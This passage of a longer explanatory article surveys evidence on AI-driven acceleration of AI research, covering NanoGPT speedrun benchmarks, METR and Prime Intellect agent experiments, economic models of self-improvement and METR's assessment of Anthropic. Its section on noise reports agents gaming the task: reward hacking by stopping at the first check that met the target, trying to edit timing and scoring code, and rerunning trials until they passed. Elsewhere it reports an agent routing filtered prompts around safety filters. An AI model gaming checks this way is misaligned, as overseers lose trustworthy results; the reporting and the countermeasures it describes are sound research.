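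Kaplan's statement is about capabilities, so it covers reinforcement learning and other post-training as well as the kind of pretraining progress that the speedrun measures. It also doesn't imply that developers could have made the same progress with little compute. Estimates of algorithmic progress count only the compute for the final training run, not for the experiments that led to it, and Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

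## Measuring AI agents on training speedruns

Estimates of frontier progress don't show how much of it came from AI agents, but at small scale researchers can directly test how well agents make this kind of progress. Every speedrun record comes with its code, so researchers can start an agent from any point in the contest's history, let it experiment, and compare its progress with what people achieved from the same point.

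Four of the 77 records in the official list to March 2026 credit an AI system alongside a human, according to METR. *Aster* reports gains of 0.9 percent for Locus, 1.3 percent for Hiverge and 1.6 percent for Aster itself. The fourth system, Station, raised the minimum learning rate and added an early stage of training on short sequences. METR classes all four contributions as shallow or moderate, but finds them similar to a random sample of recent human records. The list doesn't include the agents' failed attempts, the compute they used or how much their human partners guided them. To learn more, researchers have asked agents to reproduce a known record, beat the current one, or compete with people on cost.

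### Reproducing known records

Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, turned the first 21 records into 19 tasks, leaving out one that came purely from a PyTorch upgrade. In each task, the agent received the code for one record and tried to match the next. It worked either without help or with one or more of three kinds of hint: pseudocode, a description in ordinary language, and a short paper explaining the change. The score was

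fraction of speed-up recovered = (old record − agent's time) / (old record − next human record)

If people cut the time from 200 seconds to 190 and the agent reaches 196, it has recovered 0.4 of the speed-up.

The researchers tested o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with five search procedures, each limited to 20 attempts. The simplest procedure, which made 20 independent changes to the original code, generally did as well as or better than the others, which built on the best earlier attempts or repaired broken ones. Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20 percent of the human speed-up on average. Hints helped, but the agents still struggled to reproduce the human gains, and often couldn't implement an improvement even after reading how it worked. Later records tended to be harder to reproduce.

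Models have since become much better at this kind of work, but they have also learned about the old records from their training text. When METR asked Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 about the speedrun, both named specific changes from records 13, 14 and 18. If either model did well on Zhao and colleagues' tasks today, it would be hard to tell how much of its score came from memory.

*NanoGPT-Bench*, a newer test from Intology, the company behind Locus, covers a longer stretch of progress. According to Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, each agent had about 2.7 days on one server, without internet access, to match five months of human work. Codex, Claude Code and Autoresearch recovered only 9.3 percent of the human progress. They used most of their compute to tune hyperparameters and tended to avoid implementing algorithmic changes, even ones they had reasoned about. The 9.3 percent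 is not comparable with the 20 percent ceiling from 2025, which was an average over single records. Intology develops a rival research agent, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise the weaknesses of general-purpose ones.

### Comparing agents with human cost

An older approach gives people and agents the same amount of time. For the benchmark RE-Bench, Wijk and colleagues (2024) collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 human experts at seven research-engineering problems. METR observes that agents have tended to beat people on short time budgets and fall behind on long ones, so which side wins depends on the time limit.

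In July 2026 METR proposed measuring an agent's expenditure horizon, the budget at which the agent and people achieve the same improvement. Beyond that budget, people achieve more for the same money. For example, if people need $2,500 for each 1 percent of speed-up and the agent has gained exactly 1 percent after spending $2,500, the horizon is $2,500.

METR explains the typical shape of the agent's curve by comparing research to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the low branches picks those apples quickly and then stops, while a person with a ladder picks more slowly but can keep going. Running the agent a second time doesn't double the harvest, because it has already picked the apples it can reach.

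At the crossing point, the agent and the people have spent the same amount for the same result, so the agent has saved nothing and the horizon doesn't measure savings. The saving is largest earlier, when another dollar spent on the agent starts to buy less improvement than it would if spent on people. Suppose an agent gains 0.6 percent for its first $500 and then slows down sharply. People would have needed $1,500 for that gain, so a developer could save $1,000 by using the agent for the first $500 and then switching to people.

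### The human curve

METR based the human curve on two sources. It interviewed two prolific contestants about six of their records. Together, these took 142 hours and produced a 9.8 percent speed-up, or about 14 hours per 1 percent. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 read the code and discussion for every record and estimate the work involved. These estimates averaged 10 hours per 1 percent, but they were too low for the six interview records. Multiplying them by a correction factor of 1.58 gives about 16 hours. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400 per 1 percent, which METR rounds to $2,500.

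The correction is based on only six records, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.07 to 2.62. This uncertainty alone gives a cost range of about $1,600 to $3,900 per 1 percent. The model's estimates also matched the contestants' own figures poorly for individual records. One contestant spent 40 hours on a small change that the model estimated would take about 7 hours.

METR's count omits some human effort. One of the two contestants estimated spending another 500 hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas. Spread over that contestant's 18 records, this is 28 hours per record, more than the average of 24 hours that METR counted. Three of the six records also drew on outside papers, and METR leaves out the time spent on that research. The human cost is therefore probably higher than $2,500, which would make the agents look better by comparison.

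### The agents' curves

METR ran six models, ranging from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Each started from record 78, set in March 2026 at 85.56 seconds, and could spend up to $10,000 over five days on model use and experiments. The agents had four servers with eight H100s each, so they could test several ideas at once. METR then re-ran, at least 40 times, every solution that an agent claimed was an improvement.

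GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, so their horizons were zero. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Opus 4.8 had the largest final gain, about 1.5 percent, followed by GPT-5.5 with about 1 percent. Each gain is comparable to one or two typical human contributions. At METR's estimated rate, $10,000 of human work would have produced a gain of about 4 percent.

The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the two best models' changes and judged about 70 percent of the ideas good enough to merge into the contest code. Those ideas accounted for roughly 60 percent of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50 percent of GPT-5.5's. The useful gains were therefore about 0.9 and 0.5 percent, which people could have achieved for around $2,250 and $1,250.

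The best contributions were still real engineering. GPT-5.5 examined the timing of its training steps and rewrote the code that feeds text to the processors, for a gain of about 0.4 percent. The maintainer called this the "coolest one" of the batch. Opus 4.8 cut the training schedule from 1,450 steps to 1,390 by devoting a larger share to the final stage, in which the model reads longer passages. Most of the other changes were small adjustments to settings, which the maintainer thought were less likely to help with other models.

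The horizon depends heavily on the assumed cost of human work. METR recalculated it for two other values.

| Human cost of a 1 percent speed-up | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold rise in the cost of human work raises Opus 4.8's horizon 120-fold. When human work is cheap, the human curve is steep and overtakes the agent's almost immediately, at a gain of 0.12 percent, or a tenth of a second. When human work is expensive, the curves cross only after the agent has made nearly all of its progress. The ranking of the two models also reverses at the lowest human cost. The $14,400 horizon is above the $10,000 budget for a run, so METR did not observe that crossing directly.

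The final gain is a more robust result because it doesn't depend on wages. It also limits how far cheaper experiments could raise the horizon. People could match Opus 4.8's full 1.5 percent gain for about $3,750, so even if its experiments had been free, its horizon could not have exceeded about $3,750 unless it had also found better ideas.

METR concludes that agents working alone had a modest effect on progress in the speedrun, because their horizons were small compared with the roughly $250,000 of human labour that it estimates went into the contest.

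### Thousands of runs on the optimizer track

In May 2026, Prime Intellect reported results that look far more impressive. Codex, running GPT-5.5, and Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, worked on the contest's optimizer track for two weeks and used about 14,000 GPU-hours. The GPUs alone would have cost about $48,000 at $3.44 an hour, the 2024 price for an H100, which is somewhat less powerful than the GPUs used. Claude Code reached the target in 2,930 steps and Codex in 2,950, compared with the best human record of 2,990.

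The agents relied heavily on people's work to reach their results. According to Prime Intellect's *Autonomous Speedrunning Experiment*, the best public record was 3,225 steps when the agents began. Contestants lowered it by 235 steps during the experiment and at one point overtook both agents, which could read the contestants' proposals on the internet. Claude Code's final entry used Contra-Muon, a variant of Muon that the agent found in a proposal after staff restarted it. In a separate phase, when the company required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline.

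A critic quoted by Trendshift called the results overblown because nearly all the gains came from copying human records and open proposals. Prime Intellect largely agrees about the source of the ideas, saying the agents were good at combining and tuning methods but needed new human records to keep improving. Combining other people's ideas well is still useful research work, and many human contestants do the same, but it doesn't show that agents could keep making progress if people stopped contributing.

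The agents were also not fully autonomous. Staff intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress, but sometimes to stop rule-breaking or redirect an agent that was stuck on one idea. Claude Code repeatedly reported that its work was finished and waited for instructions, which wasted about 22 hours in the first run alone.

In August Prime Intellect reported a more controlled experiment with 153 runs by 18 models. The agents had no internet access and started from a tuned baseline of 3,290 steps. By then a contestant had claimed a record of 2,600 steps, so the company scored each model by how much of the 690-step gap it closed. The table shows part of the company's leaderboard.

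| Model and agent software | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Length of run | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Claude Code | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 days | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 days | 54% |
| Kimi K3, Prime Agent | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 days | 52% |
| Kimi K3, Kimi Code | 3,135 | 2,974 | 5.1 days | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 days | 39% |
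| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 days | 36% |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 days | 8% |

Most of the models found similar ideas, but the stronger ones tested them better. They repeated borderline experiments, removed components that no longer helped, and returned to ideas that had failed with an earlier version of the code. Fable 5 improved its result by 31 steps with one late retest. Weaker models often rejected a method after one run, or mistook their own programming errors for evidence against it.

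Kimi K3 spent one series of experiments on the formula that Muon uses to even out the strengths of different directions. In a simulation, it found coefficients that brought the strengths within 0.1 percent of 1, whereas the usual ones leave them between about 0.68 and 1.13. When it tried the new coefficients in training, the loss was 0.002 higher, so it dropped the idea.

The ranking is less certain than the table suggests. Two runs of the same model and software typically differed by about 54 steps after 24 hours, so the 35-step gap between Fable 5 and Opus 5 at that point could be due to chance. The company usually started at least three runs per model and continued only the most promising one, for a length of time that varied widely between models. Fable 5's final lead of 194 steps is too large to be explained by variation of that size, but its best run also lasted three times as long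 as Opus 5's.

Fable 5's score may also be too low. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Anthropic's safety filters screened prompts to Fable 5 for AI model engineering, among other topics, and that Claude Code passed flagged prompts to the weaker Opus 4.8. If this happened during the speedrun, Opus 4.8 did some of the work credited to Fable 5.

Prime Intellect has a commercial interest in these results because it trains models and builds tools for autonomous research. Kimi K3 did 44 steps better with Prime Agent, the company's own software, than with Kimi Code, but that difference could easily be noise. The company has published its code and full records of the agents' work, so outsiders can check the results and look for other explanations.

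### Why the two studies look so different

METR's best agent improved its starting point by 1.5 percent, compared with 17 percent for Fable 5. Most of this difference comes from where the agents started.

| | METR, July | Prime Intellect, May | Prime Intellect, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Training time | Training steps | Training steps |
| Starting point | Record 78 | Reference optimizer, 3,500 steps | Tuned baseline, 3,290 steps |
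| Budget | $10,000 per model | 14,000 GPU-hours for two agents | About 1,700 GPU-hours for the longest listed run |
| Best result against the human record | 1.5% less time than record 78 | 2% fewer steps | 5% more steps |

METR's agents started from a program that contestants had already improved 77 times, including four times with the help of an AI system. In August, Prime Intellect's agents started well behind the human record, from a point where contestants had already shown that a 21 percent reduction was possible. The May agents improved on the best human result by 2 percent, which is close to METR's result. Fable 5 did not reach the human record.

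Two models were tested in both METR's experiment and the August one, so the comparison doesn't depend only on newer models being better. Opus 4.8 gained 1.5 percent from METR's starting point and 8.3 percent from Prime Intellect's. GPT-5.5 gained 1 percent and 1.7 percent, although its August run lasted only about a day. The different scoring rules probably also contributed to the gap. On the optimizer track an agent can accept a slow calculation if it saves steps, while METR's agents had to save time.

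Newer models seem to be better. Starting from the same baseline, Fable 5 saved 280 steps in 24 hours, while Opus 4.8 saved 110. The May experiment used far more compute than METR's, but this explains less than the headline figures suggest, because Fable 5's best run needed only about 1,700 GPU-hours. At the same $3.44 an hour, that is roughly $5,700, excluding discarded runs and the cost of the model itself.

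It is also uncertain whether Fable 5 was 5 percent behind the best human method. Prime Intellect used a stricter standard than the contest's, requiring eight runs to average below 3.27859, which raised the baseline from 3,250 steps to 3,290. If the human entry also needed 40 more steps to pass, Fable 5 would have closed 87 percent of the gap.

### Training-speed tests by AI developers

AI developers run their own versions of these tests and publish some results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. According to Prime Intellect, Anthropic's version involves optimising a small model on an ordinary CPU server, while OpenAI's is the main speedrun, run on a single H100 for less than a day.

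In the newest available result on Anthropic's task, Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, made the small model's training 69.61 times faster, according to Data Science Dojo. This is more than twice the speedup that contestants achieved in the speedrun's first 22 months, but the two figures are not comparable because each depends on how slow the original program was. Standard techniques alone made Karpathy's tutorial program 11 times faster.

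These tests are also now too easy for their scores to distinguish the strongest models from expert researchers. Anthropic said in June that recent models had passed the highest human baselines on many of its automated research tasks, and that it kept the scores only to follow trends. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explains that the company had stopped running the tasks by September.

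The September card instead includes METR's findings from a "Budget NanoGPT Speedrun", a constrained version of the contest. Mythos 5.1 did much better than Fable 5 and Opus 5. METR considers it plausible that Anthropic trained its models specifically for similar tasks, in which case the result would overstate their ability on unfamiliar research problems. Mythos 5.1 did worse than experts on two tasks that require more judgement, one of them an open-ended research report.

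In CoBench, another test in the card, a model gets a snapshot of Anthropic's code, logs and internal messages from a past date and must find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Opus 5, the reverse of their order on the budget speedrun. Staff found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful in practice, so Anthropic suspects that it scored lower because it investigated for less time. Even so, the reversed order is a reason not to treat speedrun scores as a general measure of research ability.

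### Noise and brittle tuning

An agent can run hundreds of experiments, so it is very likely to find some that look good by chance. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of its solution in METR's experiment. If none of 650 variants had any real effect and each timing had a standard deviation of 0.3 percent, the best variant would typically appear about 0.9 percent faster than it really was. Averaging eight runs per variant would reduce this false gain to about 0.3 percent, which is still as large as many real improvements to the speedrun.

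Differences between machines add to the problem. METR describes a human entry whose author reran the code behind the official record of 86.10 seconds and got 86.74. The author's new code took 86.22 seconds on the same machine, so the maintainer subtracted the 0.52-second improvement from the official time. An agent that compared its own timings with the published record could mistake a difference between machines for a gain or loss from its code.

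The better agents learned to deal with noise. Prime Intellect gave its agents a slightly high estimate of the variation between training runs, and in 62 of about 100 agent runs, the agent measured the variation itself. In 42 runs, the agent also found that repeating the same code with the same random seed changes the loss, though by much less. It could then compare two methods on one seed and detect smaller differences with the same amount of compute.

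Some changes produce a real gain, but only for the exact target. In METR's experiment, Opus 4.8 trained past the scheduled end and stopped at the first check that met the target loss. GPT-5.5 stopped updating a large part of the network once the loss was within about 0.001 of the target. The maintainer rejected both changes as brittle, although freezing some weights late in training is a reasonable idea in itself. METR regards such changes as a special case of reward hacking, which means raising a score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task.

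Agents also tried to cheat more directly in early versions of METR's task. METR then moved the timer and scoring code into files the agent could not edit, checked that the model was untrained when the clock started, and did its own calculation of the loss from the model's predictions. In Prime Intellect's earlier experiments, agents had run extra trials until they passed the significance test. For the August runs, the company fixed the eight random seeds, and an AI monitor produced hundreds of reports without finding any cheating.

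### Remembered solutions

METR first started some agents from record 12, set in November 2024, but decided not to use the results as evidence. Opus 4.7 wrote that it would "apply known speedrun improvements" and introduced a change from record 14. GPT-5.5 never mentioned remembering anything, but made changes very similar to those in records 18, 22 and 24. An agent's written reasoning is therefore not enough to rule out that it remembered later records.

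Starting from a recent record reduces this problem, but record 78 already included improvements found by AI systems, so some of the easiest gains for an agent were no longer available. Opus 4.8's training data ran to May 2026, two months after that record, but the model showed no knowledge of later records when METR asked about them.

Prime Intellect blocked internet access in August, but the models could still use what they had learned in training. Their training cut-off dates differed, and the contestants' proposals from that spring were public. Some of the newer models' advantage could therefore come from having more of the relevant work in their training data, even though they had to implement and test it themselves.

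### The cost of experiments

Experiments accounted for 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most of METR's agent runs. By contrast, one human contestant METR interviewed had spent about $3,000 on processors over 18 records, or less than $170 per record, and often used a free online service. This contestant formed a theory by looking at the model's weights or errors, then ran a few tests. Another contestant said that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute."

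METR thinks its set-up encouraged waste by giving the agents constant access to 32 processors. Better instructions might reduce the expense considerably, but current agents also rely on extensive search to make up for having few new ideas. METR and Prime Intellect scored their agents on a single small model, so their results don't show whether the agents' changes would work at other sizes. Some of autoresearch's changes did work at other sizes on nanochat.

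## From agent performance to faster frontier research

The skill that lets an AI agent take 1.5 percent off a speedrun record speeds up frontier training only if similar agents can do a useful share of a developer's research tasks and researchers spend the time this frees on other valuable work. The developer also needs enough processors to test the extra ideas, and those ideas must still bring gains after the easy ones run out. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) treats this chain as a loop in which more capable models add research labour, which increases total research effort, which produces more capable models. A large gain at one point in the loop can become a small one further along. In October 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about 12 times as productive, while the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

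### From research tasks to research labour

Agents are better suited to speedruns than to much of a frontier researcher's work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reviews system cards in which models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on optimisation problems, but solve few complex debugging problems. An agent's expenditure horizon on the speedrun is therefore weak evidence of how much of a researcher's week it could take over.

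That share limits the benefit. Suppose a project takes ten days, five on tasks that AI can speed up and five on tasks it can't. If AI makes the first group of tasks ten times faster, the project takes

5/10 + 5 = 5.5 days

and the researcher finishes 1.8 times as many projects. A tenfold gain on half the tasks less than doubles output, and even instant answers on those tasks would only double it. If AI sped up nine of the ten days' work tenfold, output would rise 5.3-fold.

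This example assumes that every project needs both kinds of work in fixed proportions, but a researcher can often replace one with the other, for instance by testing two designs instead of thinking hard about which is better. Economists often represent partial substitution with the Cobb-Douglas function, in which output is multiplied by the speed-up raised to the power of the tasks' original share of the time. Here that gives 10^0.5, or about 3.2, which is quite different from the result under fixed proportions.

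A similar limit applies to the algorithms themselves. Cunningham and colleagues consider a training process with two necessary parts, whose compute requirements add together. If each part uses half the compute and AI makes only one of them ten times more efficient, the total gain is again 1.8. They expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as in a speedrun, causing growth spurts that stall when the part AI hasn't improved uses most of the compute. A spurt also ends when a part can't be made more efficient, for example because it already makes full use of the hardware.

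### From research effort to progress

Cunningham and colleagues start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. A simplified version is

growth rate of A = R · A^(−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when the compute needed for a given capability halves. R is research effort, which combines human researchers, AI systems doing research and the processors that run experiments. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 0, constant effort produces the same percentage gain every year. If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the percentage gain from the same effort.

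To estimate β, they assume that efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year. Efficiency grows at a steady rate only if R rises just fast enough to offset the fall in A^(−β), so β equals the growth rate of effort divided by the growth rate of efficiency, which is 1 here. If a developer then froze its effort, A would rise from 1 to 2.1 in the first year, 3.2 in the second and 4.3 in the third. The yearly gain would fall from 2.1-fold in the first year to 1.3-fold in the third.

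Now suppose that effort keeps tripling every year and AI doubles it once, on top of that trend. Efficiency at first grows twice as fast as before, but after a year only 1.2 times as fast. The developer's lead levels off at about eight months, with methods twice as efficient as it would otherwise have had. For progress to stay at double speed, effort would have to grow ninefold a year instead of threefold, so AI's contribution would have to triple every year.

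Better models might supply that growth themselves. Cunningham and colleagues call the acceleration self-sustaining if it continues without more people or compute. Using the Epoch Capabilities Index, they estimate that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. With β at 1, research effort must double each time efficiency does to maintain the pace, so each point must raise research productivity by about 15 percent. From engineers' reported gains, they estimate that each point has raised it by about 9 percent since coding agents appeared. Doubling efficiency would then raise effort only 1.5-fold, and progress would slow without more people or compute. They describe the calculation as very rough and think the productivity gain per point has been rising.

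The result depends heavily on the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. The table varies only that rate and keeps their other assumptions, including the yearly tripling of effort.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | β | Productivity gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6, the speedrun's rate in FLOP | 2.3 | 36% |
| 3, the rate they use | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10, a recent estimate that they cite for all methods together | 0.5 | 7% |

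At the highest rate, a return of 9 percent would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. The speedrun's rate makes such acceleration look remote, but combining that rate with the figure for effort underestimates the return to frontier developers' research. The rate leaves out post-training and better training text, while the effort figure covers everything those developers do.

In a note for METR (2026), Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, two of the paper's authors, call the effect of better AI models on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship in the model. They find no overwhelming evidence for any particular bottleneck and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues instead that friction will keep the trend closer to linear, even with AI at the centre of development.

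### Must researchers test ideas at frontier scale?

Extra labour helps less if there isn't enough compute to test new ideas promptly. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10 percent of its research and development compute in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. Researchers disagree about how large those experiments need to be.

People who expect compute to limit the gain argue that researchers must test ideas near frontier scale. For example, the SOAP optimizer trained a 621-million-parameter model successfully but diverged at 8 billion. Suppose a developer can run 20 large tests a year. If AI raises the number of ideas from 20 to 200, the developer can still test only 20 of them at that scale. The extra ideas help only if the developer can pick out the best 20 from smaller tests or by judgement. Each large test also becomes more expensive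 as frontier models grow.

The opposing argument is that large tests have been getting scarcer for years without stopping progress. According to figures Cunningham and colleagues cite, training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, while the total computing power of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. At rates of 4.5-fold and 3.3-fold, the number of frontier-sized runs that all the chips could perform would fall by 27 percent a year, to about a fifth after five years. If progress depended on such runs, it should have slowed sharply. It didn't, so small experiments were apparently enough.

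That inference has two weaknesses. According to the same paper, developers were also increasing their staff by a factor of 2 to 3 a year, and the extra researchers may have made up for scarcer experiments. Some of the measured progress may also have required no new discoveries, because the transformer's advantage over older methods grows with compute.

Whitfill and Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to test whether labour can replace compute in AI research. Two versions of their model gave opposite answers. When they counted research compute in the ordinary way, labour could readily replace it. When they allowed for the growing size of frontier models, the two inputs were complements, so more of one helped little without more of the other. Choosing between the two versions raises the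 original dispute again, and the data don't resolve it.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers could randomly assign teams different amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The speedrun can't replace the randomized experiment, because its full-scale test costs less than a dollar.

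### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct public evidence about a frontier developer comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, a small team examined internal benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. thezvi reproduces the main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so the company had made about two years of progress at its earlier rate in one year.

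Overall, METR judges that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Employees said that AI helped mainly by assisting people rather than by working alone, so tests of autonomous agents on speedruns may miss most of the effect.

The benchmark result is sensitive to the method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that other reasonable analyses gave accelerations from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure: Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'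 are.

The estimate also relies on a few models that outsiders can't test. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher than the acceleration of 1.7 given earlier in Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 because METR included newer, unreleased models. The index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, which could exaggerate the improvement in practical work. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration.

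METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement for conclusions beyond the benchmark trend, particularly those about causes and bottlenecks. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that finding, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the work.

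### How much of the acceleration came from AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It reached this figure partly by elimination. METR concluded from the data that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, adds that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it lasted. METR agrees that such causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Interviews and staff surveys were consistent with a large effect from AI, but most of the reasoning behind the 80 percent is redacted.

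OpenAI's history is a problem for the argument from persistence. As nostalgebraist points out, the company's 2024 acceleration also lasted, although coding agents were then too weak to be a likely cause. Anthropic's later acceleration is visible even without its unreleased models and could likewise have come from reasoning models. A lasting doubling therefore doesn't by itself show that AI was doing the research. METR also saw internal measures of pretraining and reinforcement learning efficiency, which might distinguish the two explanations, but outsiders can't check them.

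Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts that AI made researchers more productive but disputes its share of the credit. A developer whose researchers can test more ideas has a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

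If labour and research compute rise by the same factor, labour accounts for 55 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying METR's 80 percent by that share gives 44 percent for AI labour, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that the true share is below half.

METR's finding about training compute doesn't resolve this objection, since a developer can expand its experiments without making its final runs grow any faster. The two estimates may also measure different things. If Anthropic bought the extra processors only because AI researchers could use them, then without AI it would have had neither the labour nor the compute, and it would be reasonable to credit AI with both. But if Anthropic would have bought the processors anyway, only the labour is attributable to AI.

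The objection also affects what we can infer from METR's result about experiment compute. Davidson argues that if extra labour doubled progress while compute growth stayed the same, that rules out the strictest views about bottlenecks, although compute could still become a limit later. If research compute also grew faster, the doubling is much weaker evidence that extra labour can speed up progress without extra compute.

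### Productivity, code and progress

Self-reported productivity has been a poor measure of research output. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) recounts that experienced open-source developers in METR's 2025 trial took 19 percent longer with AI but believed it had sped them up. The tools have since improved a great deal, but the trial has become hard to repeat. In February, METR (2026) reported that many developers now refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Losing the people who benefit most probably made the measured speed-up too low. Some participants also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

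A METR (2026) survey of technical workers, published in May, found a median self-reported speed-up of a factor of 3, but an increase in the value of the work of only a factor of 1.4 to 2. People can feel much faster because AI quickly completes low-value tasks that they would otherwise have skipped.

Anthropic's own surveys gave higher figures, with staff estimating a roughly fourfold gain from Claude Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked the company to disclose the question's wording and how long people had spent answering it. METR (2026) criticised another Anthropic survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. The 12-fold figure from October came from interviews and informal Slack polls, and was about double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express'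 *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into them and faster individuals don't necessarily make a faster company.

Code volume is easier to count but harder to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported a widely quoted eightfold rise in the lines of code each engineer merged per day between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In a July note, METR researcher Thomas Kwa tried to convert this rise into research output (METR, 2026). If researchers had spent half their time coding, and the new code was as useful per line as the old, the Cobb-Douglas function implies that output was multiplied by 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

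If every project needed coding and other work in fixed proportions, and each took half the time, then even instant coding could only double the number of projects and the amount of code. An eightfold increase in code means either that researchers have found ways to replace other work with code, or that much of the extra code is less valuable. One person who replied to Kwa favours the second explanation, suggesting that people now test more ideas in code but find good ones about as often as before. Kwa's colleagues at METR also disagree about the assumptions and the conclusion.

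Progress in models depends less directly on any individual's productivity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's result to the labour it would require. Suppose better algorithms and more training compute each contribute a factor of 3 a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Two years of progress in one year would be an 81-fold increase. If compute still triples, algorithms must improve 27-fold, which is three years of gains at their earlier rate.

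Cotra then assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so that algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. Tripling the pace of progress without faster growth in compute therefore requires nine times as much labour. Because the size and cause of the acceleration are uncertain, Cotra estimates the requirement at 4 to 9 times, and at perhaps 10 times once several months of faster progress have used up the easier ideas. A tenfold increase here means that each researcher works ten times as fast. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because they would duplicate one another's work and have to wait for one another.

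The same assumptions, without the allowance for harder ideas, can turn each productivity figure into an overall pace.

| Measure | Reported gain | Implied pace of model improvement |
|---|---|---|
| METR's survey of technical workers, value of work | 1.4–2 | 1.1–1.2 |
| Kwa's estimate from code volume | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| Anthropic's staff polls | 12 | 2.2 |

A 12-fold gain in labour is therefore compatible with a twofold gain in progress. Cotra finds the agreement surprisingly close, but it only weakly confirms either number, because the weights in the calculation are guesses. Someone who mistook Anthropic's eightfold rise in code for an eightfold rise in labour would get 1.9, the same as METR's benchmark result.

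### OpenAI's account and the missing comparison

OpenAI credits the 2026 fall in its pretraining loss mainly to long-term research and compute, but says AI has also contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. By analogy with its models' sudden success in mathematics, it thinks many fundamental pretraining advances could conceivably come in quick succession as soon as 2027. But it acknowledges that deep learning relies more on experiments than mathematics does. The dispute over experiment compute therefore bears directly on this forecast.

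AI could contribute substantially to progress even if the rate of progress stayed steady. For example, AI might write most of a developer's code while the developer's capability index keeps rising at its old rate. The developer could then report no speed-up and still call AI a major factor in its recent gains.

If ideas are getting harder to find, a developer needs ever more research effort to keep improving at the same rate. AI could supply much of that extra effort while the index continued along its old trend. Measuring research acceleration means comparing a developer's progress with what it would have achieved without AI, which nobody observes. Cunningham and colleagues would like to see randomised trials of how much extra capability adds to researchers' productivity. A developer could run one by restricting some teams to older models, if it were willing to slow those teams down.

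## A worked extrapolation, checked against frontier results

The calculation below turns the speedrun record into a yearly rate of improvement for frontier training methods. It counts FLOP from 2019 to the March 2026 record and stops there because the two largest later entries rely on big tables of word sequences.

### From the record to a range

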